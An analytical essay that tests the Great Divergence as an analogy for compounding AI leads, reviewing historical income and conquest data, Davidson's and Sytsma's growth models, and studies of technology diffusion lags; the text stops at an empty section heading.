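# What the Great Divergence can and cannot show about compounding leads in AI

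## The historical gap and the claim about AI

The Great Divergence is economic historians' name for the process by which western Europe and offshoots such as the United States came to have much higher incomes per person than Asia. Around 1700, the richest regions of Europe and China had roughly similar incomes. By 1900, the average western European had more than four times the income of the average East Asian. From about 1500 to 1914, European states also took control of most of the world's land. Some writers on artificial intelligence treat this history as a precedent. They argue that a small early advantage compounded until nobody could challenge those who held it, and that the same could happen with a company, country or AI system that gets slightly ahead.

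The term Great Divergence refers only to the income gap, though wealth and conquest are often grouped together as "the rise of the West". The two have different dates, partly different winners and perhaps different causes, so evidence about one doesn't automatically support an argument based on the other.

### The income gap

An OECD chapter by the economic historians Bolt and van Zanden shows the size of the gap. It gives income per head by region in 2011 US dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries.

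| Region (Bolt and van Zanden) | 1820 | 1900 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 2,307 | 4,724 | +105% |
| Western offshoots | 2,513 | 7,741 | +208% |
| East Asia | 1,089 | 1,086 | about 0 |
| South and Southeast Asia | 929 | 994 | +7% |

Western Europe's income per head was 2.1 times East Asia's in 1820 and 4.3 times in 1900, though the data are too rough to rely on the second digit. Bolt and van Zanden rate their own 1820 data for both regions as only "moderate", meaning that historians worked from indirect evidence. They give South and Southeast Asia the lowest grade.

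Historians dispute when the gap began to open. An older school said 1500 or even 1300, Kenneth Pomeranz (who coined the term in 2000) originally said about 1800, and Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, say about 1700. The answer depends heavily on which places are compared. Broadberry, Guan and Li (2021), in *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, estimate that in 1700 China as a whole had 55 percent of the income per head of Europe's richest country, while China's richest region was still roughly level with it. The European leader at that date was the Netherlands, with 1.9 million people against China's 138 million, so comparing it with a Chinese region seems fairer than comparing it with all of China. The estimate for China's richest region assumes that its income per head was always 75 percent above the national average. Later regional estimates, summarised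 by VoxChina, are close enough to that for this comparison, putting the Yangzi Delta 64 to 67 percent above the average at three dates between 1400 and 1850 and 52 percent above it at a fourth.

A gap can widen a great deal for reasons other than the lead itself, which matters for anyone using these reconstructions as a story about a lead. Britain's income per head grew by 0.34 percent a year between the 1690s and the 1830s on Broadberry and Zhai's figures, or about 60 percent in all. Over the same decades, China's fell by 37 percent in Broadberry and colleagues' series. On those numbers, about half of the widening came from China getting poorer, which Broadberry and Zhai attribute largely to population growing faster than farmland, along with falling efficiency. Neither cause has any obvious connection with Britain being ahead.

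### The conquests

The most commonly quoted figure for European conquest is 84 percent of the globe. It comes from *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015) by Philip Hoffman, an economic historian at Caltech. In a History News Network interview about the book, also titled *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, he says that Europeans conquered 84 percent of the globe between 1492 and 1914, which is looser than what he counted. His total is the share of the world's land surface, excluding Antarctica, that Europeans controlled in 1914 or had controlled earlier. It includes Europe itself (about 8 percent of that surface), the Russian Empire, and former colonies in the Americas that had long been independent, including the United States. Excluding Europe still leaves about 76 percent.

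Hoffman traced the 1914 figure to a 1973 book by the historian D. K. Fieldhouse, who cited no source for it, but Hoffman's own recalculation supports it, giving between 83.0 and 84.4 percent. The figure for 1800 is less certain. Hoffman uses 35 percent, again from Fieldhouse, but his recalculation gave anything from 36 to 51 percent, depending on how much of the land that Europeans claimed in the Americas and in Russian Asia they really controlled. The historian Walter Scheidel (2017), reviewing the book, writes that Europeans laid claim to about half the planet by 1800, which is compatible with Hoffman's figure because Europeans claimed more land than they controlled.

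All of these also measure land, so Siberia adds far more to the total than Bengal, regardless of how many people live in each. China, which had more inhabitants than any European state, never became a colony, and neither did Japan or the Ottoman Empire, as Hoffman points out in Caltech Magazine's *The Power of Gunpowder*.

The dates are the best reason for treating conquest and income separately. In 1800, Europeans already controlled at least a third of the world's land, but industrialisation had barely started in Britain and had not reached the rest of Europe. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024), which announces a new version of the standard dataset on long-run incomes, dates the acceleration of the world economy to after 1820. Industrial wealth may well have helped with the later conquests, but it came too late for the earlier ones. Hoffman explains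 European conquest by rival rulers' heavy spending on gunpowder warfare.

Russia complicates the claim that the rich simply conquered the poor. Its empire makes up a good part of the 84 percent, yet Bolt and van Zanden put eastern Europe's income per head in 1820 at $818, below East Asia's. This is another of their lowest-grade estimates, so the ranking could be wrong.

Hoffman thinks that conquest raised wages in Britain but left the average European worse off. He grants that some would credit those higher wages, and the cotton that slaves grew, with setting off the Industrial Revolution, though he doubts it. Because this is still disputed, we can't assume the answer and count wealth and conquest as two confirmations of a single process.

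### What it means for an AI lead to compound

A compounding lead is one that causes the leader to advance faster, which widens the gap further. People also call this snowballing. Those who expect it in AI usually have some mixture of the following in mind.

One way a lead in AI can compound is through research. A developer whose model writes good code and designs good experiments can hand part of its own research to that model. The research then goes faster, the next model arrives sooner or is better, and the developer can hand over more of the work.

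A lead in AI can also compound through revenue. A better model attracts more paying customers, and the developer spends their payments on chips and data centres to train an even better model.

Then there are contests, where one side's gain is the other side's loss. Better AI might help a company take a rival's customers, or help a state break into an enemy's computers or win a war. Each win leaves the winner with more resources for the next contest and the loser with fewer.

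All of these loops widen the lead only if the gain goes mainly to the leader. If the follower can rent the leader's model, read the same papers and raise money from the same investors, both speed up and the gap may stay the same.

Suppose that two developers score 110 and 100 on some scale of capability, and that both improve by 50 percent a year. After three years they score 371 and 338. The difference has more than tripled, but the lead has not compounded, because the leader is still 10 percent ahead and the follower still needs just under three months to reach the leader's current score. Now suppose that being ahead raises the leader's growth to 60 percent a year while the follower's stays at 50. After three years the scores are 451 and 338, the leader is a third ahead, and the follower needs between eight and nine months to reach the leader's current score.

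The example uses two measures. A lead in level is how far ahead the leader is at one moment, as a ratio or a difference. A lead in time is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. At the start, the lead is 10 percent, or 10 points, in level and just under three months in time.

A lead measured as a ratio of incomes can grow while the same lead measured in years shrinks, as happened in the Great Divergence. Western Europe's lead over East Asia doubled as a ratio between 1820 and 1900. But East Asia reached western Europe's 1820 income in the 1960s, on Bolt and van Zanden's figures, and its 1900 income in the 1980s. The lead in time therefore fell from more than 140 years to between 80 and 90.

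Followers catch up partly through diffusion, the spread of technology through trade, imitation, migration, publication or theft. Japan, for example, was borrowing European weapons and military know-how by 1914, and Hoffman calls it the only non-European power besides the United States that would dare stand up to European armies and navies.

In AI, the leads in question are mostly in frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given date. OpenAI's GPT-3 was a frontier model in 2020 but is no longer one. A developer can therefore lose its place at the frontier without its model getting any worse.

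A compounding lead might end in an intelligence explosion, a hypothesised period in which AI systems improve AI systems, each round faster than the last. For example, one generation of systems might take a year to build its successor, which might take six months to build the next, which might take three. The research route described above might look like this if nothing else slowed it down.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage large enough to let its holder dominate the whole world. A state that could disable every rival's weapons in an afternoon, at little risk to itself, would have one. Being the richest or the first is far from enough. An intelligence explosion would not automatically give a developer this advantage, since several developers might go through an explosion at about the same time. Slower gains might also produce a decisive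 strategic advantage without an explosion.

### Three claims and four mismatches

People use the historical comparison to support claims of very different strength, and they can easily slip from a modest claim to a bold one.

The modest claim is that a small lead *can* become a large one. One clear case would establish this, and the Great Divergence comes close, since leading regions that were roughly level in 1700 were far apart by the nineteenth century. But evidence that the early lead caused the later growth is missing. Western Europe's income doubled between 1820 and 1900 while East Asia's stood still, and these figures would be the same if Europe had grown for reasons unrelated to its lead. Showing that the lead compounded requires an account of how the early advantage produced the later gains.

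The claim that a small lead *usually* becomes a large one is different because it is about frequency, and one case tells us very little about frequency, however much of the world it covers. The right evidence would be a list of early leads chosen without regard to how they ended. Some early leaders did fall behind. In the eleventh century, on Broadberry and Zhai's estimates, Britain had less than half the income per head of Kaifeng Fu, the district around the Chinese capital, but by the eighteenth century even China's richest region had fallen behind Britain.

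The boldest claim is that a small lead *will* become a large one in AI. Whether most leads elsewhere grow or fade does not settle this, because AI research might differ in some important way from cotton mills and warships. The answer depends on facts about AI developers, such as how much a better model speeds up research and how soon rivals get the results, which European history cannot supply.

Even as indirect evidence, the history differs from the AI case in four ways. AI developers and AI systems may copy and coordinate with one another at very different speeds from early modern states. The European winners were many rival states, trading companies and settler populations, while the fear about AI usually concerns one company, country or system. The historical changes took centuries, but AI scenarios often take years or months. Finally, people chose western Europe as the example because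 it won, and this selection on the outcome leaves out cases that began the same way and ended differently.

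## Growth models of when a lead widens

A gap between two economies can widen for two reasons. The leading economy may grow faster because of something unrelated to its lead, such as cheaper coal or fewer wars. Or the lead itself may make it grow faster, in which case the lead compounds.

An outside cause doesn't have to be strong to open a large gap. If one country's income per head grows by 1 percent a year while another's stands still, the first will be about 4.5 times as rich after 150 years. The lead widens without reinforcing itself, since the growth advantage stays at one percentage point throughout. Western Europe's actual growth advantage over East Asia was similar, at roughly 0.9 percentage points a year from 1820 to 1900 on Bolt and van Zanden's figures.

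A compounding lead can produce the same gap. Suppose a country starts 10 percent richer than its rival, and its growth advantage rises with its lead, from just under 0.2 percentage points a year to about 2.8. After 150 years, it is also about 4.5 times as rich as its rival.

Halfway through, the country with the compounding lead is ahead by less than 1.5 to 1, while a country with the same 10 percent start and the same final ratio but a constant growth advantage would be ahead by 2.2 to 1. Even with good figures for every decade, though, the income gap alone can't show which cause was at work, because outside causes can also strengthen over time. If coal and steam mattered more in 1880 than in 1820, they would have produced an accelerating gap without any help from the lead. Evidence that British firms paid for new inventions out of profits they earned by being ahead would point to the lead.

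### The same path, twenty years apart

A gap can also widen between two economies that follow the same path. Suppose a follower repeats everything the leader did, 20 years later. The lead in time stays at 20 years, but whether the lead in level widens depends on the shape of the path.

If both economies grow at 3 percent a year and the leader is 20 years ahead, the leader's output stays at 1.8 times the follower's, because 20 years of growth at 3 percent multiplies output by 1.8.

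Now suppose growth is superexponential, meaning that the percentage rate rises over time. In a simple version, the leader's output after t years is 1/(100 − t) and the follower's is 1/(120 − t). The table scales both so that the leader starts at 100.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's growth per year | Follower's growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 83 | 1.2 | 1% | 0.8% |
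| 50 | 200 | 143 | 1.4 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 90 | 1,000 | 333 | 3 | 10% | 3.3% |
| 99 | 10,000 | 476 | 21 | 100% | 4.8% |

The follower is 20 years behind the leader in every row. In year 99 it is where the leader was in year 79. The leader is 21 times ahead by then because it grew faster in those 20 years than in any earlier 20 years.

This formula follows from assuming that an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. The leader grows faster because it is bigger, so its lead in level compounds. But the follower would grow just as fast if the leader did not exist. This compounding is therefore much milder than the kind in which the follower also takes longer and longer to reach the leader's position.

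The formula gives infinite output at t = 100, so something must slow the leader before then. It might run short of energy or materials, run out of useful things to invent, or find that machines can't build other machines any faster. If the leader stops at 10,000 in year 99 and the follower continues along the same path, the follower is still behind by ten to one in year 110 but draws level in year 119, 20 years after the leader stopped. To make its lead permanent, the leader would have to act during those years, for example by seizing resources that the follower needs.

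In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that if AI develops like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, a technological lead of between four months and three years would probably be enough for one group to take over the world, and that leads of that length are fairly common. He withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021; "DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage). He explains there that he had mistakenly treated a lead in ideas as a lead in time.

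In Kokotajlo's toy model, a project makes progress in proportion to the number of ideas it can use. If every project keeps its ideas to itself, the leader gets further ahead in ideas but stays the same distance ahead in time. He compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they are still three seconds apart at full speed. If most new ideas are public, they speed up both projects equally, and the lead in time shrinks. For example, a follower that is 90 ideas behind and gains 30 a year needs three years to reach the leader's present position. If shared discoveries make everyone ten times faster, it needs less than four months. Kokotajlo still thought that a single company might gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30 percent of the important research.

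### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson applies the math of superexponential growth to countries. National economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, so countries that grow at the same rate keep their relative sizes. Davidson expects this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in his scenario automates both mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output to spend on still more of them. Growth would accelerate, and would do so sooner in bigger economies. Without trade or copying, the biggest economy would end up producing more than 99 percent of the world's output.

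Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly, so even this starting point is in dispute.

Growth would also have to become extremely fast. When output doubles at a steady pace, the leader's advantage in size depends on how many doublings fit into the time by which it is ahead. In Davidson's example, one country's economy is 50 percent bigger than its rival's, which puts it 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of about 3 percent. If both economies later double every two years and the leader is still 14 years ahead, it is seven doublings ahead, which makes its economy 128 times as big. A smaller initial lead needs faster growth to produce the same gap. If two economies split world output 51 to 49, the bigger one is only about 16 months ahead, and output would have to double every two to three months to fit seven doublings into that time. Davidson finds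 it plausible that doubling times could eventually fall to weeks.

He then considers four objections.

Countries that trade extensively with each other grow more like one large economy than like separate ones. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries traded with each other, their combined economy would be larger and would outgrow the American one. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output for the argument to work. He thinks a lead in AI might take the United States past that threshold, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold around the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

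This is a large concession, because the argument now applies only to a country that produces most of the world's output. A developer or country that is slightly ahead in AI produces far less than that. Something else has to turn its small lead in AI into a huge lead in output before superexponential growth can widen the gap, and the comparison with Britain doesn't show what that would be.

It is also hard for one country to do without trade. Making advanced chips takes many specialised steps in different countries, and Davidson gives the example of the United States having to rediscover everything known by ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. He replies that a sudden break would hurt every country. If output fell to a third of its previous level everywhere, a country that had more than half of it before would still have more than half. The leader might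 also separate gradually, or use the threat of separation to negotiate a trade deal that still let it pull ahead. If economies were doubling every year or faster, the loss would be brief.

The length of the setback depends on when the leader stops trading. If an economy's growth rate is proportional to its output, cutting output to a third also cuts the growth rate to a third, which sends the economy back to an earlier point on its path. The leader in the table would lose 20 years by stopping trade in year 90 but only two years by stopping in year 99. The setback is short only once growth is already very fast, so until then the leader has to keep trading with the countries it wants to outgrow.

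Davidson takes diffusion more seriously than the other objections. The country at the frontier has to make discoveries, while the countries behind it can copy them, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for much of the late twentieth century. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American training techniques and improving on them. Davidson thinks the mere announcement of OpenAI's o1 model made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Customers can also train their own models on the outputs of a model they rent, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

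He also expects much of the diffusion to happen through ordinary business. AI systems can supply enormous amounts of mental work, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. An American AI company could therefore make a lot of money by having its systems teach German workers to build better robots in German factories. Those robots would then build the next generation there too. If several American companies competed for such contracts, the German firms might keep most of the profit.

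To stop this, a government would have to ban its own companies from making some of their most profitable sales. Davidson doubts that the United States would do that to democratic countries, but he can imagine two situations in which someone might try. A small group that had seized power in a coup could use obedient AI systems to control trade. Or the United States and its allies could extend their existing export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries, and a bloc led by China could do the same to them. He says diffusion is the part of the argument he is least certain about. There is a separate dispute about how fast rivals could copy if AI sped up copying too.

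The last objection is that forming one bloc sets a precedent for forming another. Suppose 100 people each control an equal share of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and people who foresee this might prefer that nobody starts. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a national government could stop its own regions from breaking away. Both seem reasonable, but a government's power over its regions doesn't help an alliance of several countries, which he considers the most likely candidate.

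He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion. He doesn't know whether any country would make that effort, and he deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would go to war to stop it. He thinks a single company is less likely to succeed than a country, but he still finds a company's success "strikingly plausible".

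### Feedback against catching up

Davidson considers diffusion as an objection, while Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the American policy research organisation RAND, includes it in a model from the start. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models a leader and a follower, each of which could be a country or a bloc of countries. Both have AGI that can replace human workers in any job. The leader begins with a temporary advantage, and Sytsma examines whether its lead fades or grows once that advantage has gone.

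Sytsma tracks gaps in four things: how good each side's technology is, how widely it has deployed AI across its economy, how much computing hardware it has for running AI, and how much other capital it has, such as machinery and buildings. These four gaps determine the gap in income.

He measures each gap as a logarithm. A gap of zero means the two sides are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. Doubling a log gap squares the ratio, so a lead of 3 to 1 becomes 9 to 1 after one doubling and 81 to 1 after two.

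When hardware is plentiful, two equations govern the model. In words, they are:

Yearly change in technology gap = outside advantage − decay × technology gap + learning × deployment gap

Yearly change in deployment gap = outside advantage − decay × deployment gap + uptake × technology gap

The outside advantages are anything that helps the leader but doesn't come from its lead, such as better laboratories or friendlier regulation. They last between three months and two years, depending on the scenario, and then fade. Decay is the rate at which the follower catches up through copying and its own investment, and each gap has its own rate. A decay rate of 0.14 would halve a gap in about five years if nothing else affected it. Learning is how much the leader's technology improves through learning by doing as it uses more AI. Uptake is how much more AI the leader uses because its technology is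 better.

The equations therefore separate the two causes of a widening gap. An outside advantage can open a gap, but once the advantage fades, decay closes the gap unless learning and uptake are strong enough to keep it open.

To see how strong learning and uptake have to be, suppose that both are 0.1 and that both decay rates are 0.2. If the technology gap is held at 1, the deployment gap rises until decay stops it at 0.5. But a deployment gap of 0.5 can support a technology gap of only 0.25, a quarter of the original, so both gaps shrink once the technology gap is no longer held fixed.

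In one of his illustrative cases, Sytsma sets learning and uptake higher, at 0.9. A technology gap of 1 then raises the deployment gap to 4.5, which can support a technology gap of about 20. That is far larger than the initial gap, so the loop widens both gaps.

In general, the gaps grow when the product of the learning and uptake feedbacks is greater than the product of the two decay rates. If both decay rates are 0.2, the threshold is 0.04. Feedbacks of 0.1 each have a product of 0.01, so the two sides converge. With feedbacks of 0.9 each, the product is 0.81 and they diverge.

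Under this rule, any lead grows if the feedbacks are strong enough, and even a huge lead eventually fades if they are too weak. The initial size of the lead affects only the timing. With feedbacks of 0.9 and plenty of hardware, the log gaps double about once a year, so a 10 percent lead in income would take between five and six years to become a hundredfold lead, and a 1 percent lead about nine. This is the strongest support any of these models gives to the idea that a tiny head start could be decisive, and it depends entirely on the feedbacks being strong.

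A shortage of hardware slows this process, because the leader can learn only from the AI that it has the chips and electricity to run. But the shortage can also protect the leader. If the leader spends its extra income on hardware, it can run more AI, which improves its technology and raises its income again. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat, and it has a similar threshold of its own. His illustrative case with feedbacks of 0.9 is above that threshold too, but the log gaps now double only every four to five years.

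A shortage of other capital matters less. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment in factories and machinery delays the widening of the income gap but can't make two diverging economies converge.

### What the simulations assume

Nobody knows the real strength of these feedbacks, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values chosen at random and looked at the income gap after 20 years.

| Outcome in year 20 | Share of Sytsma's runs |
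|---|---|
| Converging | 21% |
| Diverging, but less than a hundredfold gap | 28% |
| Hundredfold gap reached | 51% |

Between 20 and 24 percent of runs converged, whether the leader's outside advantage lasted three months or two years. A longer advantage mainly made a hundredfold gap more common among the runs that diverged.

The hundredfold gap is an extreme result. To reach it in 20 years from a level start, the leader has to outgrow the follower by about 26 percentage points a year, whereas western Europe outgrew East Asia by 0.9 points a year in the nineteenth century. Of the 2,024 runs that reached it, 1,942 included self-reinforcing technology, which Sytsma also calls an intelligence explosion. Another 80 depended on the leader reinvesting its income in hardware, and only two depended on deployment alone.

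Technology is self-reinforcing when the decay rate of the technology gap is negative. Better AI then speeds up AI research so much that the gap grows by itself, even after the follower has copied what it can. The two sides always diverge in this case, so no rule about learning and uptake is needed.

But Sytsma's choice of values makes this case very common. He drew the term that governs the technology gap from a range between −0.30, where the gap shrinks quickly, and 0.50, where it grows quickly, with every value equally likely. Five-eighths of that range is above zero, so his choice guaranteed that about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would diverge.

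Of the roughly 2,500 runs with self-reinforcing technology, 78 percent reached the hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 without it, only 82 (between 5 and 6 percent) did, and more than half converged. The overall figure of 51 percent therefore mostly reflects how often self-reinforcement came up in the draw. If its chance of coming up were one in ten and everything else stayed the same, about 13 percent of runs would be expected to reach a hundredfold gap.

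Sytsma had some evidence for the lower end of the range, since studies of research spending commonly assume that technical knowledge loses about 15 percent of its value a year. The upper end is much more speculative. He started with an estimate that improvements in AI software are equivalent to doubling its computing power every six months, and supposed that automating AI research would quadruple that rate for the leader alone. He then assumed that half of the improvement matters for the economy as a whole and that a quarter of the resulting speed-up remains after the follower copies the leader. That gives 0.53, which he rounded down to 0.5.

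Sytsma also seems to mix up the two causes of a widening gap in this calculation. He calculates how much faster the leader's technology would improve if only the leader had automated its research. That is a fixed advantage in speed, which would widen the log gap by the same amount every year. But his model multiplies this number by the existing log gap, so a bigger gap grows faster. The two approaches give the same result only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. The model understates the advantage he calculated when the gap is smaller than that, and increasingly overstates it as the gap grows larger.

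Sytsma lets learning and uptake each take any value from 0 to 1 because, he says, these effects are "entirely without empirical precedent." He based the decay rates on things like the spread of smartphones, and they never exceed 0.36. As a result, the feedbacks are usually far above the threshold even when the technology gap decays. At the midpoints of the ranges, learning multiplied by uptake is 0.25, against a threshold of about 0.03. If hardware were unlimited, more than four in five of these runs would diverge. Many of them converge only because hardware is limited. At the midpoints, the hardware loop falls just short of its own threshold.

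That helps explain why deployment alone so rarely led to a hundredfold gap. Sytsma points out that the leader usually runs into a hardware limit as it deploys more AI, after which reinvestment in hardware becomes the main driver of the gap. So we can learn little from the two runs he attributes to deployment alone about whether learning from deployment matters. Such learning also contributes to most of the runs he counts under hardware or self-reinforcing technology.

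The runs in the middle row of the table count as diverging because their gaps would eventually grow without limit if the model ran long enough. But in year 20 the leader's income is on average only 1.3 times the follower's. A typical outside advantage lasting six months would produce a bigger gap on its own, before any feedback. For two decades, many of these runs would probably look like leads that had faded or stalled. Adding them to the hundredfold runs brings the share that diverge to nearly 80 percent, which is correct about the equations but misleading about how often a leader becomes dominant.

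Some of the head starts in these simulations are large. Each outside advantage ranges from 0 to 1 on the log scale per year. A value of 0.5 puts the leader's technology about 65 percent ahead after one year, and the highest value puts it about seven times ahead after two. The simulations therefore show what might happen after a wide range of leads, including some that most people would consider overwhelming.

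### Whether the follower can respond

Sytsma also tested two policies the follower could adopt once the leader was five times as rich. The more forceful one, which he calls full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its research. At medium strength, it prevented the hundredfold gap in 68 percent of the cases without self-reinforcing technology but only 6 percent of the cases with it. The other policy, which limits the leader's access to foreign markets, prevented the gap in 14.5 percent and less than 1 percent of those cases, respectively.

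The contrast is less informative than it looks, because Sytsma chose the strength of the policies himself. The medium version of full-stack denial subtracts 0.04 from the term that governs the technology gap. When technology is self-reinforcing, that term averages 0.25, so the policy leaves it above zero in more than nine draws out of ten, and the gap keeps growing. A policy strong enough to make the term negative would work much better, but the model can't show whether a real government could achieve that.

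The result about timing seems more solid, at least within the model. Acting early is more effective because the gap is smaller and has had less time to compound. A companion article by Sytsma, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs reached that gap in about three years.

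Some of what Sytsma left out would probably make the lead less durable. He assumes that a follower closes the same fraction of the gap each year, however large the gap is. If a larger gap gave the follower more to copy and so let it close a larger fraction, fewer leads would grow, and those that did would level off at some very large size. His model also omits trade in goods between the two sides and any third country that the follower could join forces with. Both matter a great deal in Davidson's argument, where a country with a quarter of world output loses to a bloc of all the others. In Sytsma's model, the same country would win if its feedbacks were strong enough.

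The result also depends on the assumption that AI can replace people in every job. Sytsma worked out a version in which people remain useful for some of the work. While people still do a large part of the work, each additional AI system adds less to output, which weakens every feedback that runs through deployment. Divergence is still possible, but it could take longer to show up in incomes.

Sytsma says his results describe how competition might behave under different conditions and are not forecasts. Read that way, they are mainly useful for identifying two things to measure besides research speed-ups and copying: how much a developer learns from its customers, and how much of its extra income it spends on hardware.

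## Lead times when change takes centuries and when it takes months

How long a lead will last depends on how fast followers copy. Economic historians have measured this for technologies from the spinning machine to the mobile phone. Most of their figures are in decades, but many AI scenarios unfold over months. To apply the figures to AI, we need to know which parts of copying would speed up.

### How long technologies took to spread

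In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted major technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, based on data for 15 technologies in 166 countries. Comin and Mestieri found a similar average of 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017). Individual adoption times varied enormously around these averages.

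| Technology (Comin and Mestieri) | Year of invention | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning spindles | 1779 | 130 years |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |

The data don't always go back far enough to show when a technology first arrived in a country, so Comin and Mestieri inferred the date from how its use grew later. The number of telephone lines, for example, rises steeply at first and then more steadily. A country whose curve is still bending when another's has straightened out probably got telephones later.

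This assumes that the curve has the same basic shape everywhere. When Comin and Mestieri let the shape vary, the data were still compatible with a common shape in 94 percent of cases. They also threw out about a third of their estimates, which were either too imprecise or put a technology's arrival implausibly long before its invention.

These lags run from the date of invention, so they include years when the leading countries had not adopted the technology either. The lead is the difference between the lags of early and late adopters, and it shrank sharply. On Comin and Mestieri's fitted trends, a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to reach a typical Western country and 79 years to reach a typical country elsewhere, a lead of 42 years. For a technology invented in 1980, the same trends give lags of about 11 and 14.5 years, a lead of less than four years.

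Over roughly the same period, growth in the leading economies about doubled, from 0.9 percent a year in nineteenth-century western Europe to a long-run Western rate of around 2 percent. Copying sped up far more. This is some evidence against assuming that followers copy at a fixed speed while leaders accelerate, although the change took more than a century.

Getting a technology sooner didn't mean using it as much as Western countries did. Comin and Mestieri also estimated intensity of use, which is roughly how much of a technology a country ends up using, allowing for its income and its late start. Their fitted trend implies that non-Western countries used a technology invented in 1820 about 55 percent as intensively as Western ones, but one invented in 1980 only 25 percent as intensively. The trend explains only 11 percent of the variation, so both figures are rough, especially the second.

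During the Great Divergence, the ratio of Western to non-Western income per head rose from 1.9 in 1820 to 7.2 in 2000. Comin and Mestieri's model reproduces about three-quarters of that increase from differences in when technologies arrived and how intensively they were used alone. Late arrival mattered a lot in the nineteenth century, and low intensity mattered a lot in the twentieth. Comin and Mestieri don't try to explain why intensity diverged, so their results can't show whether the Western lead caused it.

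For AI, the distinction between having a technology and using it intensively seems at least as important as how long the technology takes to arrive. A developer might learn a rival's training method within weeks and still lack the chips to use it on the same scale.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries' use of a typical technology converges by about 4 percent a year, which would halve a gap in about 17 years. Convergence was three times faster for technologies developed since 1925. This is compatible with the finding that intensity diverged, because poorer countries can narrow the gap in cars and then in computers, yet still end up further behind on computers than they did on cars.

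*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a more recent study by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extends the data to newer technologies. It estimates an average lag of 41 years across 31 technologies, but only seven years for 3G mobile networks and two for 4G. The 4G data count everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. This weakens the study's finding that poorer economies use 4G at 135 percent of the intensity of rich ones.

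The same study gives average lags of 56 years for solar power and 37 for electric cars. The lags seem to be this long mainly because Fink and colleagues start counting long before either technology was cheap enough for most buyers. They date solar power to a silicon cell that Bell Labs made in 1954 and electric cars to a General Motors prototype from 1973. Anyone estimating a lag for AI would also have to choose a starting date, and could pick the first neural networks in the 1950s or a model released last spring.

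In Fink and colleagues' data, differences between technologies also explain about twice as much of the variation in lags as differences between countries do. The average lag across ships, tractors and telephones is therefore a poor guide to any particular new technology.

The sample also has a selection problem, because Comin and Mestieri chose technologies with good data for both rich and poor countries. A technology that its inventors kept to themselves could hardly have been included. The lags measure how fast technologies spread when they did spread, which is less useful for judging a leader determined to keep its methods secret.

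### Britain's share of world output

In his article for Forethought, Davidson takes a different number from the same history, Britain's eightfold rise. He uses it to argue that the United States could go from 25 percent of world output to about 70 percent, well above the 50 percent his argument requires.

His footnotes show how he got these figures. Britain's share rose eightfold, from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. Multiplying the American share by eight would give 200 percent, so he instead multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's. That ratio is now 1 to 3. Multiplied by eight, it becomes 8 to 3, which gives America 73 percent of the total.

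Using the odds is reasonable because when a country's share is tiny, its share and its odds rise by nearly the same factor. Britain's odds rose by a factor of 8.6 between those dates. The dates are a problem, though, because Davidson starts counting in 1500 and the Industrial Revolution began in the late eighteenth century.

Angus Maddison, the economist who began the standard dataset on long-run incomes, estimated Britain's share of world output at about 1 percent in 1500, 3 percent in 1700 and 5 percent in 1820. The share peaked at 9 percent in 1870 and fell to about 8 percent by 1913. It had therefore tripled by 1700, when Britain had almost no factories.

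A later starting date makes the projected American share much smaller. From 1700 to the peak in 1870, Britain's odds rose by a factor of about 3.2, and the same rise would take the United States to 52 percent. From 1820 to 1870 the factor is about 1.9, which would take it to less than 40 percent. Whether the American share passes Davidson's threshold easily, barely or not at all depends on how much of Britain's earlier rise counts as part of the Industrial Revolution.

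Britain, the first industrial country, produced less than a tenth of the world's output even at its peak. Its experience doesn't show that a country already producing a quarter of the world's output, let alone half, can keep multiplying the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's.

The United States would also have to pull ahead much faster than Britain did. Over the four centuries Davidson considers, Britain outgrew the rest of the world by about half a percentage point a year. To increase the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's eightfold in ten years, the United States would have to outgrow everyone else combined by more than 20 points a year. AI might make that possible, but the case for it has to rest on what AI can do, because Britain's share of world output adds almost nothing to it.

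### Thirty years at industrial speed

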